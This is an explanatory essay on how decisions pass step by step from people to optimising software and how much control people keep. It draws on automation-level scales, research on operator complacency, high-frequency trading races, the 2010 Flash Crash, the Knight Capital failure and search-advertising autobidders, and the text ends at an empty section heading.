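# How decisions pass step by step from people to automated optimising agents, and what control people keep

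## What it means to hand a decision to an optimising agent

An optimising agent is software that chooses actions to score as well as it can on a stated objective, within stated limits. These programs trade shares, bid for advertising space and set prices in online shops. More recently, they have begun to do office work and shopping for people who instruct them in ordinary language. People once did all of these jobs themselves. Software usually took over a job one part at a time, and sometimes ended up doing the whole job. Engineers and psychologists have studied such transfers since the 1970s, at first in undersea vehicles, cockpits and industrial control rooms. Much of what they learned about the person left in charge also applies to markets.

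In economics, the principal is the person or firm an agent acts for. The principal gives the agent an objective, which is a quantity to raise or lower, such as sales or cost per sale, and usually some constraints, such as a budget or a price ceiling. A delegation step transfers one more part of a decision from a person to software. Principal-agent theory developed around human agents, who have their own interests and whom the principal can monitor only imperfectly. Stocker and Lehr (2025) apply it to software in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*. They point out that the user seldom built the program, and that its developer, an advertiser or the platform it runs on may also have shaped the objective. They call such parties "shadow principals".

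The word "agent" has no settled meaning in computing. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that even the leading AI companies define it differently, with OpenAI emphasising doing tasks independently for the user and Anthropic emphasising a language model directing its own steps and choice of tools. An optimising agent doesn't need a language model, and a simple stock-ordering program qualifies if it has an objective and its choices take effect.

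### Six parts of a decision, and a shop that gives them away

A decision has six parts: setting the goal, gathering information, listing the options, choosing, acting, and checking the result. For example, a shop owner might reorder 200 products every week. She sets a stock target for each product, such as ten days' worth of tinned tomatoes. To gather information, she checks the shelves and recent receipts and estimates next week's sales. Her options are the quantities she could order. She chooses a quantity for each product, sends the order, and later checks what ran out and what went stale.

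That makes 400 judgements a week, 200 estimates and 200 quantities. They depend on a stock target and a usual supplier for each product, 400 settings in all, which she changes only now and then.

She starts by buying software that forecasts sales. It replaces her 200 estimates, and she can drop the forecasts the same afternoon if they are bad. Then the software begins to recommend quantities. She still makes 200 decisions, but she now approves quantities instead of choosing them herself. Estimating sales and choosing a quantity by hand took her perhaps two minutes a product, or six hours and forty minutes a week. Approving a list at five seconds a line takes about seventeen minutes.

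Next, the software sends all the orders at six on Monday evening unless she stops them. She no longer has to choose anything, but she can object to any of the 200 orders. The program is now an optimising agent, because its choices take effect without her approval. After some uneventful months, she drops the veto and sets a spending limit of £5,000 a week, so that only orders beyond the limit need her approval. Then she lets the software pick the suppliers. Finally, she lets it revise the stock targets. It needs a higher-level goal to do this, so she tells it to maximise profit after the cost of unsold stock.

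| What the software does | Choices she must make each week | Standing settings she still controls | Taking the step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 400 | 400 | |
| Forecasts sales | 200 | 400 | Easy |
| Recommends quantities | 200, mostly "yes" | 400 | Easy while she remembers how |
| Orders unless vetoed | None; 200 chances to veto | 400 | Easy: about seventeen minutes a week to approve the list again |
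| Orders within a spending limit | None below the limit | 401 | Easy, though some unwanted goods may already have arrived |
| Picks suppliers | None below the limit | 201 | Hard: old accounts and terms have lapsed |
| Revises stock targets | None below the limit | 2 | Hardest: she has no yardstick of her own |

The early steps are easy to reverse because everything she needs is still in her head or in the shop. Handing over the choice of suppliers is harder to reverse. A wholesaler who has had no order from her for a year may have closed her account or withdrawn her thirty days' credit, and changing the software's settings won't restore either.

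Handing over the stock targets does less visible damage. Until then, she could check the orders against her own targets. Once the software sets both, they always match. Suppose it cuts lamp oil, which sells slowly. The few customers who came in for lamp oil find an empty shelf and do their whole weekly shop elsewhere. The till then records no lamp oil sales, which the software counts as a lack of demand in its next forecast, so the cut looks correct. The accounts show the loss only as a slight dip spread across 199 other products.

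She never decided to give up managing her stock. Each step saved time and looked reasonable given the one before, even without pressure from a cheaper shop down the road.

### Scales of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up the scale from which most later ones descend. Their subject was the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, where an operator can steer directly or let a computer handle part of the job. In the wording that later became standard, the ten levels are roughly these:

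1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
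10. It decides and acts on everything and ignores the person.

The shop reaches level 4 when the software recommends quantities and level 6 with the Monday veto. Ordering within a spending limit is level 7 if the owner gets a report. The scale has no level for forecasting, because its levels describe who picks and carries out an option. It also doesn't measure how much a decision covers, so the shop stays at level 7 when the software starts choosing suppliers and setting stock targets, the two steps that are hardest to reverse.

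*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) deals with the forecasting problem by dividing a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, acting), each with its own degree of automation. A shop with forecasting software is then highly automated in the analysis stage and manual in the other three. The four stages correspond roughly to the middle four of the six parts above. They leave out setting the goal and checking the result, so a program that rewrites its own stock targets looks much the same under this model as one that does not.

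*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. It names five levels after the role that remains for the user, from operator to observer, and illustrates them all with one request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

- **Operator.** The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when asked.
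- **Collaborator.** Both work from a shared plan, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any moment.
- **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks for advice. The user can comment, pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
- **Approver.** The agent comes to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a signature on something consequential. It has already picked the report's format and asks for a yes.
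- **Observer.** The agent delivers the finished report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design choice, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow job. They concede that the observer level is sometimes defensible, for instance where the material is so complex that a user's corrections would add errors, or where the agent works in a sealed test environment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that organisations build in-house, adopts the five levels and recommends stricter governance for the higher ones.

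They also separate autonomy from agency, which is the range of things an agent can do. A program that can only call a calculator, but runs all day with nobody watching, has a lot of autonomy and little agency. When the shop owner lets the software choose suppliers, she is no less involved from week to week than before, because she already wasn't approving anything below the limit. But the software can now do a wider range of things without her, which a score for autonomy alone would not show.

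### Nominal and effective control

Nominal control is a formal right to decide or to stop the agent, whether or not anyone can use it in practice. Effective control is the practical ability to notice a bad decision, correct it, and take the task back without unacceptable expense or disruption. The scales mostly record nominal control. At level 6, the shop owner has complete formal authority because she may veto any of 200 orders, but she has only five seconds per line to check a number that used to take her two minutes to work out.

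The off-switch at the observer level gives almost purely nominal control. It is useful if the user notices trouble in time and somebody can do the work once the agent stops. If the owner switches her software off after it has taken over choosing suppliers and setting targets, no orders go out on Monday, and she has to make 400 judgements and choose 400 settings after a year without practice. She would probably put up with a lot of bad ordering before switching it off.

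A principal can also lack effective control without suspecting it. Stocker and Lehr worry that users may believe they have "exclusive control" of their agents while other parties shape the objective in ways the users cannot detect. Suppose the shop's software came free from a wholesaler and ranks that wholesaler's goods slightly too high. The owner could veto any order that resulted from this bias, but she couldn't tell from her screen which orders those were.

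### Why supervisors get worse at supervising

Effective control also weakens over time, even if the software never changes. Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the control rooms of industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

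Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects, and makes the process swing around the target. After years of only monitoring, an experienced operator may work like an inexperienced one, yet machines tend to hand over control when something unusual is wrong and the operator needs better-than-average skill. The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge reported that manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has just been summoned by an alarm has no time to do this.

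Watching an automated system is no easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good control system may even hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend can no longer be corrected.

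Bainbridge's deepest objection is that the person monitoring the computer has been given "an impossible task". If a firm installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, then human judgement is a poor test of the computer's output.

The half-hour limit comes from people staring at displays, so it doesn't carry over to a shop owner who reads a list on Monday afternoons. The loss of skill and the impossible task both carry over fully. When the software orders sixty tins and her instinct is to order forty, she has no good reason to trust her instinct. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to monitor an automated plant relied on their experience of running it by hand, which later operators could not be expected to have. Likewise, if the owner sells the shop, the buyer will never have ordered stock without the software.

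Bainbridge argued from other people's studies. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested over-trust directly. They gave 24 adults, aged 19 to 43, a flight simulation with three tasks on one screen. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and balanced fuel between tanks by hand, while an automatic monitor checked four gauges for faults. Sixteen faults occurred at unpredictable moments in every ten-minute block. When the monitor caught one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the wandering pointer and press the right key. The researchers told participants beforehand that the monitor was not completely reliable and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

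The groups differed in how steady the monitor's performance was. In the first group it never changed. The monitor caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of these people, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. In the second group it alternated between those two rates from block to block. On average, the monitor caught about 72 per cent of faults in both groups. Everyone worked through twelve blocks over four sessions, and the researchers shut the monitor off for the last two blocks to simulate a total failure.

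The groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In each of the next eleven, people with the steady monitor caught significantly fewer of the faults it missed than people with the changing monitor did. After the fourth block, the changing group was catching more than 80 per cent of these faults, while the steady group's rate stayed low. The steady group improved when the monitor went off, but it never caught up. Both groups had been similarly good at spotting faults by hand, so ability does not explain the gap. The researchers were surprised that, within the steady group, it did not matter whether the monitor caught 14 faults or 9. People in that group seem to have formed an early view of the monitor and stopped checking it, even when it was missing seven faults every ten minutes.

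*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the journal version, covers two experiments with 40 people and puts the onset of over-trust at about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught the monitor's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was steady. Over-trust appeared when they also had other work to do, and the shop owner bought her software so that she could do other work.

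These were small experiments, and a fault about every 40 seconds is far more than would be acceptable in any shop or cockpit. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also be a problem with automation that is right more than 99 per cent of the time, but they did not test this. Another experiment in the same 1992 report is more encouraging. Twenty-four young adults alternated ten-minute spells of manual and automatic control, and their manual performance showed no significant loss when they took a task back. However, such short spells cannot show how people would perform after two years of automatic control. During the automatic spells, participants reported only half of the software's small errors in tracking, 40 per cent of those in monitoring and a quarter of those in fuel management.

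Even a supervisor who does not trust the machine too much can lose awareness of the situation. When researchers gave a navigation task to an expert system (a program that gives advice from stored rules) and then made the system fail, people took longer to reach decisions unaided. The delay went together with a weaker grasp of the situation, probably because people had been reading answers instead of working them out. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, states in its design standard that awareness "cannot be sustained passively", so users must have meaningful tasks whatever the level of automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined a possible remedy, intermediate levels of automation in which person and computer share a task that designers would otherwise give wholly to one or the other.

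Researchers dispute how far such findings predict behaviour outside the laboratory. In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber about models based on levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that the models may describe operators in complex systems poorly, and that human factors research should move away from constrained, artificial tasks. This concern is a good reason not to use a scale of automation levels to decide which level is safe, but it does less to undermine the narrower finding that busy people stop checking a machine that behaves the same way every day.

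Bainbridge's remedies were mostly about practice. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Otherwise, operators should run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or train on a simulator. The computer should decide by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. These measures cost money, and Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, because they so rarely give anyone a reason to step in. The shop owner could order a different twenty products by hand each week, which would take her forty minutes a week and cover every product in ten weeks. She would stay able to judge quantities, but the practice would not reopen her account with the old wholesaler.

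## Stock trading since 1987 and the race for speed

Share trading passed from people to software one part at a time over about 25 years, much as ordering did in the shop. A shop owner can keep ordering by hand if she gives up some of her week, but traders had less choice, because those who worked by hand got worse prices than rivals with computers.

### Four steps away from the trading floor

In the 1980s, large American funds took up program trading, in which a computer draws up orders for a whole list of shares at once. One use was portfolio insurance, a formula for how much a fund should sell as the market falls, so that its losses stop near a chosen floor. A simple version keeps three dollars in shares for every dollar the fund has above its floor. A fund with $100 million and a floor of $80 million would hold $60 million in shares and the rest in cash. If shares fall 10 per cent, its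 holding drops to $54 million and the whole fund to $94 million. It should now hold only $42 million in shares, so it sells $12 million.

The manager set a minimum value for the fund, and a formula now decided whether to sell in a falling market. The first funds to work this way could expect other investors to buy what they sold. Once many funds used similar formulas, a fall in prices would make them all sell together.

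On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by almost 23 per cent. One popular explanation, the cascade theory, starts with portfolio insurers selling index futures, which are contracts whose value follows a share index. The futures became cheaper than the shares, so index arbitrageurs, who trade on such gaps, bought futures and sold shares. Share prices then fell further, and the insurers' formulas required them to sell more. The American futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), doubted this explanation in its final report on the crash because it relied on assumptions that might not match how people really traded. The regulator thought the loop explained at most a brief realignment of futures and share prices, which followed from a general fall in prices and did not cause it.

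People still carried out most trades in 1987. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) notes that people on trading floors and at desks handled the large majority of transactions as late as the 1990s and early 2000s. Electronic order books then took over the matching of buyers and sellers, which floor traders had done by choosing whom to deal with. On the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), as *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) describes, orders at the best price trade first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first. Investors gained because trading became much cheaper, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, and traders whose orders reached the front of the queue also gained.

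Software also took over the timing of large orders. A fund that offers a million shares at once pushes the price down before it has sold most of them, so brokers used to sell such orders gradually, using their own judgement. With an execution algorithm, the fund still decides what to sell and how much, but the software splits this "parent" order into small "child" orders and chooses the time and size of each. Funds that did this early could hide how much they had to sell. They could still stop the program, but they no longer reviewed each sale.

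Finally, trading firms let software choose what to buy and sell. High-frequency traders run programs that trade very often and hold little at any moment. People write the strategy, set limits on positions and losses, and watch the totals. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every trade in one CME futures contract over three ordinary days in May 2010. High-frequency traders were buying just ahead of everyone else. When they were net buyers in a given second, the price rose in the next and stayed higher for the following twenty seconds.

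### Why firms pay for a microsecond

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) trace the value of speed to the design of the order book. An exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so one message always comes first, even when every firm learns the news at the same moment and has the same equipment.

Suppose a firm offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.01 each when they are worth £10.00, and news then raises their value to £10.05. Five equally fast firms, including the seller, see the news at once. The seller tries to cancel its offer, while the other four try to buy at the old price, which traders call sniping. A successful sniper makes £40 at the seller's expense. Each firm has a one in five chance of being first, so on average each sniper makes £8 and the seller loses £32.

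That firm recovers its loss from ordinary investors, who pay it a penny a share over the true value. If investors buy four lots of 1,000 shares between one piece of news and the next, the firm collects £40. After its expected loss of £32, it keeps £8, the same amount a sniper earns.

The general rule follows from this balance. Write *h* for the penny, or whatever margin the firm charges, and *J* for the jump in value. If investors trade *n* times for each jump, competition between the firms settles the margin where

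*n* × *h* = *J* − *h*

In the example, 4 × 1p = 5p − 1p. The left side is what investors pay and the right side is the prize in the race. Neither the number of fast firms nor their speed appears in the equation, so faster equipment does not enlarge the prize.

If one of the five firms buys a faster line, it wins every race and takes £40 instead of £8. The others earn nothing from racing until they buy the same line. Once they do, each firm is back to £8, minus the cost of the line. All five would be better off if none had bought it, but each is under competitive pressure to buy because a firm that held back alone would lose its share.

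Budish and colleagues tested the model on a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded near New York, both of which follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Their prices should move together, but one often moves slightly before the other. The median profitable gap between them lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The typical profit from a gap stayed about the same, so firms had to be roughly fourteen times faster to earn the same money. In total, this trade was worth about $75 million a year. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) reports that a private company opened a $300 million cable between the two cities in 2010.

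A blink takes 300 to 400 milliseconds, according to CME Group, the exchange's owner. So these gaps were already too short for people to act on in 2005, and a firm that required a person to approve each trade would have lost every race. All the later investment went into beating other machines.

Budish's estimate covered one pair of investments. Races are harder to measure across a whole market because ordinary market data record only orders that change the order book, which leaves out the messages that lose a race. Aquilina and colleagues therefore obtained all the messages between firms and the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to buy and cancellations that came too late.

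Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4 per cent of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly later than the losing one but went through first because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. About 22 per cent of trading volume took place in races, or 44 per cent under the loosest definition of a race.

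An average race was worth only about £2, but the races in each company's shares added up to roughly £1,100 a day. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races and did most of the sniping, while firms outside the six had posted more than half of the outdated offers that were hit. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at about £42 for every £1 million traded. They estimated that eliminating the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17 per cent, and that races in share markets worldwide are worth around $5 billion a year. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from one exchange in 2015, so it is rough.

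Most of the savings from computerised trading came before firms were competing over microseconds. Defenders of high-frequency trading argue that it makes markets cheaper and more efficient, but the London figures suggest that investors could keep the savings from computers without paying for the race for speed.

### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The CFTC and the SEC, which regulates American share trading, investigated together. Their staffs' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), sets out the sequence of events in New York time.

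At 2:32, a fund company that officials identified as Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-Minis (futures on the S&P 500) worth about $4.1 billion. It was worried about the European debt crisis. The market was already nervous, and standing offers to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. The company set an execution algorithm to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no minimum price and no minimum time. The sale took about twenty minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

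People had the most control when they chose those settings. A minimum price would have stopped the program automatically.

For about nine minutes, other traders absorbed the sales. High-frequency traders accumulated about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually hold. At 2:41, they began to sell some of these while trading heavily in both directions. Volume rose, so the algorithm sold faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its sales target for the next was 900. If the high-frequency traders then traded with each other until volume reached 50,000, the target rose to 4,500, even though no new long-term buyer had arrived. The price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes.

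The fastest part of the fall began at 2:45:13. Over the next 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped by another 1.7 per cent. Standing offers to buy shrank to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at CME called Stop Logic paused trading for five seconds. It starts when a chain of waiting orders would move the price beyond a set limit, which was six index points for the E-Mini. Traders can add, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopens with an auction. According to CME Group, the price was slightly higher when trading resumed and rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes. The fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, so it sold more than half of its contracts after the low.

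The fund's staff could have stopped the program at any time in those nineteen minutes. But they were selling because they feared a crisis, and the falling market may have seemed to prove them right. Other people had about four minutes to react once the steep fall began, and only seconds at its worst.

A separate crisis in many individual shares began at about 2:45. Trading firms' programs paused automatically because prices had moved beyond preset limits, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. They didn't know whether the data were wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, or whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Many firms withdrew from the market. Some went back to trading by hand, but with volume up nearly tenfold, they could follow only some of their usual shares.

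With so few buyers left, some orders to sell at any price were matched with stub quotes, the placeholder prices that firms post far from the real price to satisfy a duty to quote. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges cancelled them after the market closed. Human judgement did work, but it took about a quarter of an hour for people to check their data and for most prices to return to normal, at about 3:00.

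The fund and the exchange disputed the blame placed on the sale. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* carried a statement from Waddell & Reed, which said that its contracts made up only 1 per cent of the day's volume and that the market normally absorbs such trades easily. CME Group told the SEC that its own markets had functioned properly. However, a day's volume is a poor measure of how much a market can absorb, because much of it comes from traders who buy contracts and resell them within moments. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these short-term traders together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, while the fund was selling 75,000. A London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, also came under suspicion, and in 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing in E-Minis, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them.

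Kirilenko and colleagues also found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash as they had on the previous days. The fund's algorithm followed its settings. Checking each program separately for faults would not have prevented the crash, because the damage came from how the programs reacted to one another.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost money because of a simple software fault. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, traces the fault to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, programmers moved the code that counted how many shares an order had already bought or sold, and nobody tested Power Peg again. Without that count, it would keep trading after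 an order had been filled.

In July 2012, Knight updated the router that split its customers' orders, adding code for a New York Stock Exchange program. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg.

| When | What happened | What a person could have done |
|---|---|---|
| From 27 July | A technician updated seven of the router's eight servers and missed one | Compare the servers; Knight did not require a second person to check |
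| 1 August, 8:01 to 9:30 | An internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning "Power Peg disabled" | Investigate before trading opened; staff did not usually review these messages |
| 9:30 | The old server began sending endless child orders, and senior staff saw large positions building up | Disconnect the router |
| During the next 45 minutes | Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading, then removed the new code from the seven good servers, which spread the fault | Disconnect the router; Knight had no procedure for deciding when |
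| About 10:15 | Knight stopped the orders | Limit the loss on the shares it now held |

The router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight now owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

Knight had nominal control because it could disconnect its router at any time, but its staff could not see clearly what was going wrong. The unwanted shares appeared in an account that also held positions from other sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Disconnecting the router would also have interrupted service to customers, which may be why the technicians tried to repair it while it was running.

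Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that problem but, according to the SEC, did not consider more broadly whether its systems could stop mistaken orders.

### Limits that people set in advance

Regulators and exchanges have mostly stopped relying on people to catch a bad trade as it happens. People now set limits beforehand on what trading software may do, and other software enforces them.

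**Pre-trade limits** block an order before it reaches the market. The SEC's main rule on them, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to block orders that would take a customer or the whole firm over a preset credit or capital limit. Brokers must also block apparent duplicates and orders with an unreasonable price or size. These checks take time, so a firm racing for speed has a reason to skip them. The rule removes much of that incentive because it applies to every broker with direct access to the market.

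The rule was already in force when Knight's router failed. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The firm's chief executive had signed the required annual certificate. A limit is effective only if it covers the program that fails and can stop it.

**A kill switch** cancels a firm's outstanding orders and cuts its software off from the market. European Union rules have required one for algorithmic trading since 2018. At Knight, an automatic switch triggered by unmatched trades or a breached position limit could have stopped the router within moments. The company already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies at one trading desk, but not for the router. A switch that a person must press helps less, because that person first has to be sure something is wrong.

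**Circuit breakers** pause trading for everyone. American exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the 1987 crash, but these were not triggered during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Within weeks, the SEC was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far. The Flash Crash gives some reason to prefer pauses that apply to everyone over pauses that each firm sets for itself. CME's five-second halt stopped all trading in the E-Mini at once and gave buyers time to return, whereas firms that paused separately left the market one by one while sell orders kept coming.

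Budish, Cramton and Shim propose a more basic change, called frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together at a single price instead of handling them one at a time. In the earlier example, the firm with the outdated £10.01 offer would usually have time to cancel it before the next auction. A lead of 10 microseconds would matter only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which would happen about one time in 10,000. If the offer remained, the snipers would have to outbid each other, which would push the price up towards £10.05.

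In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim add that batching should attract larger standing offers and so make small flash crashes less likely. That seems plausible, since firms can offer more when they are less likely to lose to snipers. But batching would not have stopped Knight's router, and an algorithm with no minimum price could still sell too much in a series of auctions. Batching also would not return decisions to people, who cannot judge a trade in a tenth of a second, but it would let a firm add slower and more careful checks without losing races. Exchanges have tried or proposed short delays to reduce the advantage of speed, but Aquilina and colleagues found no broad agreement among regulators on whether to intervene.

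### How far AI systems decide trades

People wrote the rules for most of the software described so far. Newer AI systems can learn a strategy from data or work out a plan from written instructions, which would pass another part of the decision to software. Official figures give little information about how often this happens in trading. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) relies on a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the British financial regulator. The survey found that 75 per cent of the financial firms surveyed used AI and another 10 per cent planned to within three years. Of all the uses they reported, 55 per cent involved some automated decision-making, but only a small share were fully autonomous.

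The survey covers finance in general, including customer service and compliance. It counts uses of AI, not trades, so it cannot show what share of trades AI decides. AI has improved so much since 2024 that the figures probably understate its use now.

Gong expects financial firms to gradually give AI agents more important work, within set limits. An agent cannot join a regulated market as a trader in its own right, because someone must open an account, pass identity checks and accept liability for what it does. Gong therefore expects agents that trade and pay one another to appear first in decentralised finance, where software can already hold assets and trade on public blockchains without a conventional account.

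## How software took over bidding for online advertisements, since 2000

Search engines sell advertising space by auction each time someone types in a search. In the early 2000s, advertisers chose a bid for each keyword by hand. Many now give a budget and a target cost per sale to an autobidder, an agent that makes a separate bid for them in every auction. Advertisers bought some of the first bidding robots for speed, as traders did, until a change in the auction rules made speed less valuable. They continued to hand over their bidding because the software could use information they could not.

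### From bidding robots to the second-price auction

Internet advertising began in 1994 with individually negotiated contracts, usually for a few thousand dollars a month. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) describes how the company later named Overture began selling advertisements by the click in 1997. Advertisers bid for a keyword, the highest bidder got the top position on the page, and each advertiser paid its own bid whenever someone clicked its advertisement. Advertisers could change their bids at any time.

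Edelman and colleagues show why this was unstable. Suppose three advertisers compete for two positions, and the top one brings 200 clicks an hour and the lower one 100. A click is worth $10 to one advertiser, $4 to another and $2 to the last. The $4 advertiser bids $2.01 to be sure of a position, and the $10 advertiser bids $2.02 to take the top one. The two then keep outbidding each other by a cent. At about $3, the $4 advertiser would earn roughly $200 an hour in either position, so it drops back to $2.01. The $10 advertiser then lowers its bid to $2.02, and the bids start rising again.

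Advertisers who could change their bids fastest did best, which gave advertisers a reason to buy bidding robots. If one advertiser valued a click at $10, another valued it at $4, and only the first had a robot, the second would gain nothing by bidding above $2.01, because the robot would immediately outbid it. The search engine would then earn about $2 for a click worth $10 to the buyer.

Google removed much of the reason for this race in February 2002, when it introduced an auction in which each advertiser pays just enough to beat the bid below its own. Suppose three advertisers compete for two positions and each bids what a click is worth to it: $10, $4 and $2. The top position then costs $4 a click and the lower one $2, and no advertiser gains by changing its bid. Google also weights bids by a quality score, which depends partly on how often people click on the advertisement. Overture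 adopted the same pricing rule. In 2005, such auctions brought in over 98 per cent of Google's $6.14 billion revenue.

The new rule did for advertising roughly what Budish and colleagues hope batch auctions would do for shares, but it did not make bidding simple. When only one position is for sale, an advertiser should bid what a click is worth to it, because its bid decides whether it wins and the next-highest bid sets the price. With several positions, an advertiser can sometimes earn more by bidding less than a click is worth. Suppose the lower position brought 199 clicks an hour instead of 100. By bidding $10, the $10 advertiser would earn $6 on each of 200 clicks, or $1,200 an hour. By bidding $3, it would drop to the lower position, pay $2 a click and earn $1,592.

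### Handing over the bid

A keyword bid sets one price for many different clicks. Suppose a sale is worth $12 to a shoe shop. Half the people who click on its advertisement have a 10 per cent chance of buying, and the other half have a 1 per cent chance, so their clicks are worth $1.20 and 12 cents respectively. The shop can't tell them apart, so it bids the average, 66 cents. A rival with the same customers has software that can tell them apart, and it bids $1.20 or 12 cents for each click. If the winner pays the other's bid, the rival wins all the good clicks for 66 cents each. The shop wins all the poor ones for 12 cents each, which is what they are worth, so it makes no profit. The shop is then under competitive pressure to buy similar software, even though the two businesses aren't racing each other to adopt it.

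Google's software adjusts each bid for the person's device, browser, location and time of day, among other signals, according to Google's *About Target CPA bidding* (CPA stands for cost per action, usually a sale or a sign-up). An advertiser could delegate its bids in several ways:

| Method | What the advertiser sets | What the software sets |
|---|---|---|
| Manual bidding | A maximum price per click for each keyword | Nothing |
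| Enhanced cost per click | The same | Adjustments to those prices |
| Budget optimisation | Keywords and a daily budget | Every bid, to get the most clicks |
| Target CPA | A budget and an average cost per sale | Every bid, to get the most sales |
| Target return on ad spend | A budget and an average sales value per dollar spent | Every bid, to get the most sales value |

The main distinction in Google's *Target CPA bidding* is between enhanced bidding, which adjusts bids a person has set, and target bidding, which generates the bids itself.

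An advertiser who sets a target still decides which actions count as sales, but has few ways to influence a particular bid. Google discourages limits on bids because they restrict the software, and offers them only for strategies that can cover several campaigns. If an advertiser with a $10 target asks for bids 40 per cent higher on mobile phones, the software raises the target for phones to $14 instead of raising the bids directly.

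Google also recommends a target, normally the campaign's average cost per sale over the last 30 days. An advertiser who accepts it judges the agent by its own past results, much like the shop owner whose software set both her orders and her stock targets. Google advises measuring performance over at least 30 sales, so a business that makes one sale a day needs a month to learn whether a setting works.

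Advertisers can still return to manual bidding, but they would then be setting one price per keyword while competing with rivals whose software sets a price for each click.

### The autobidder's rule

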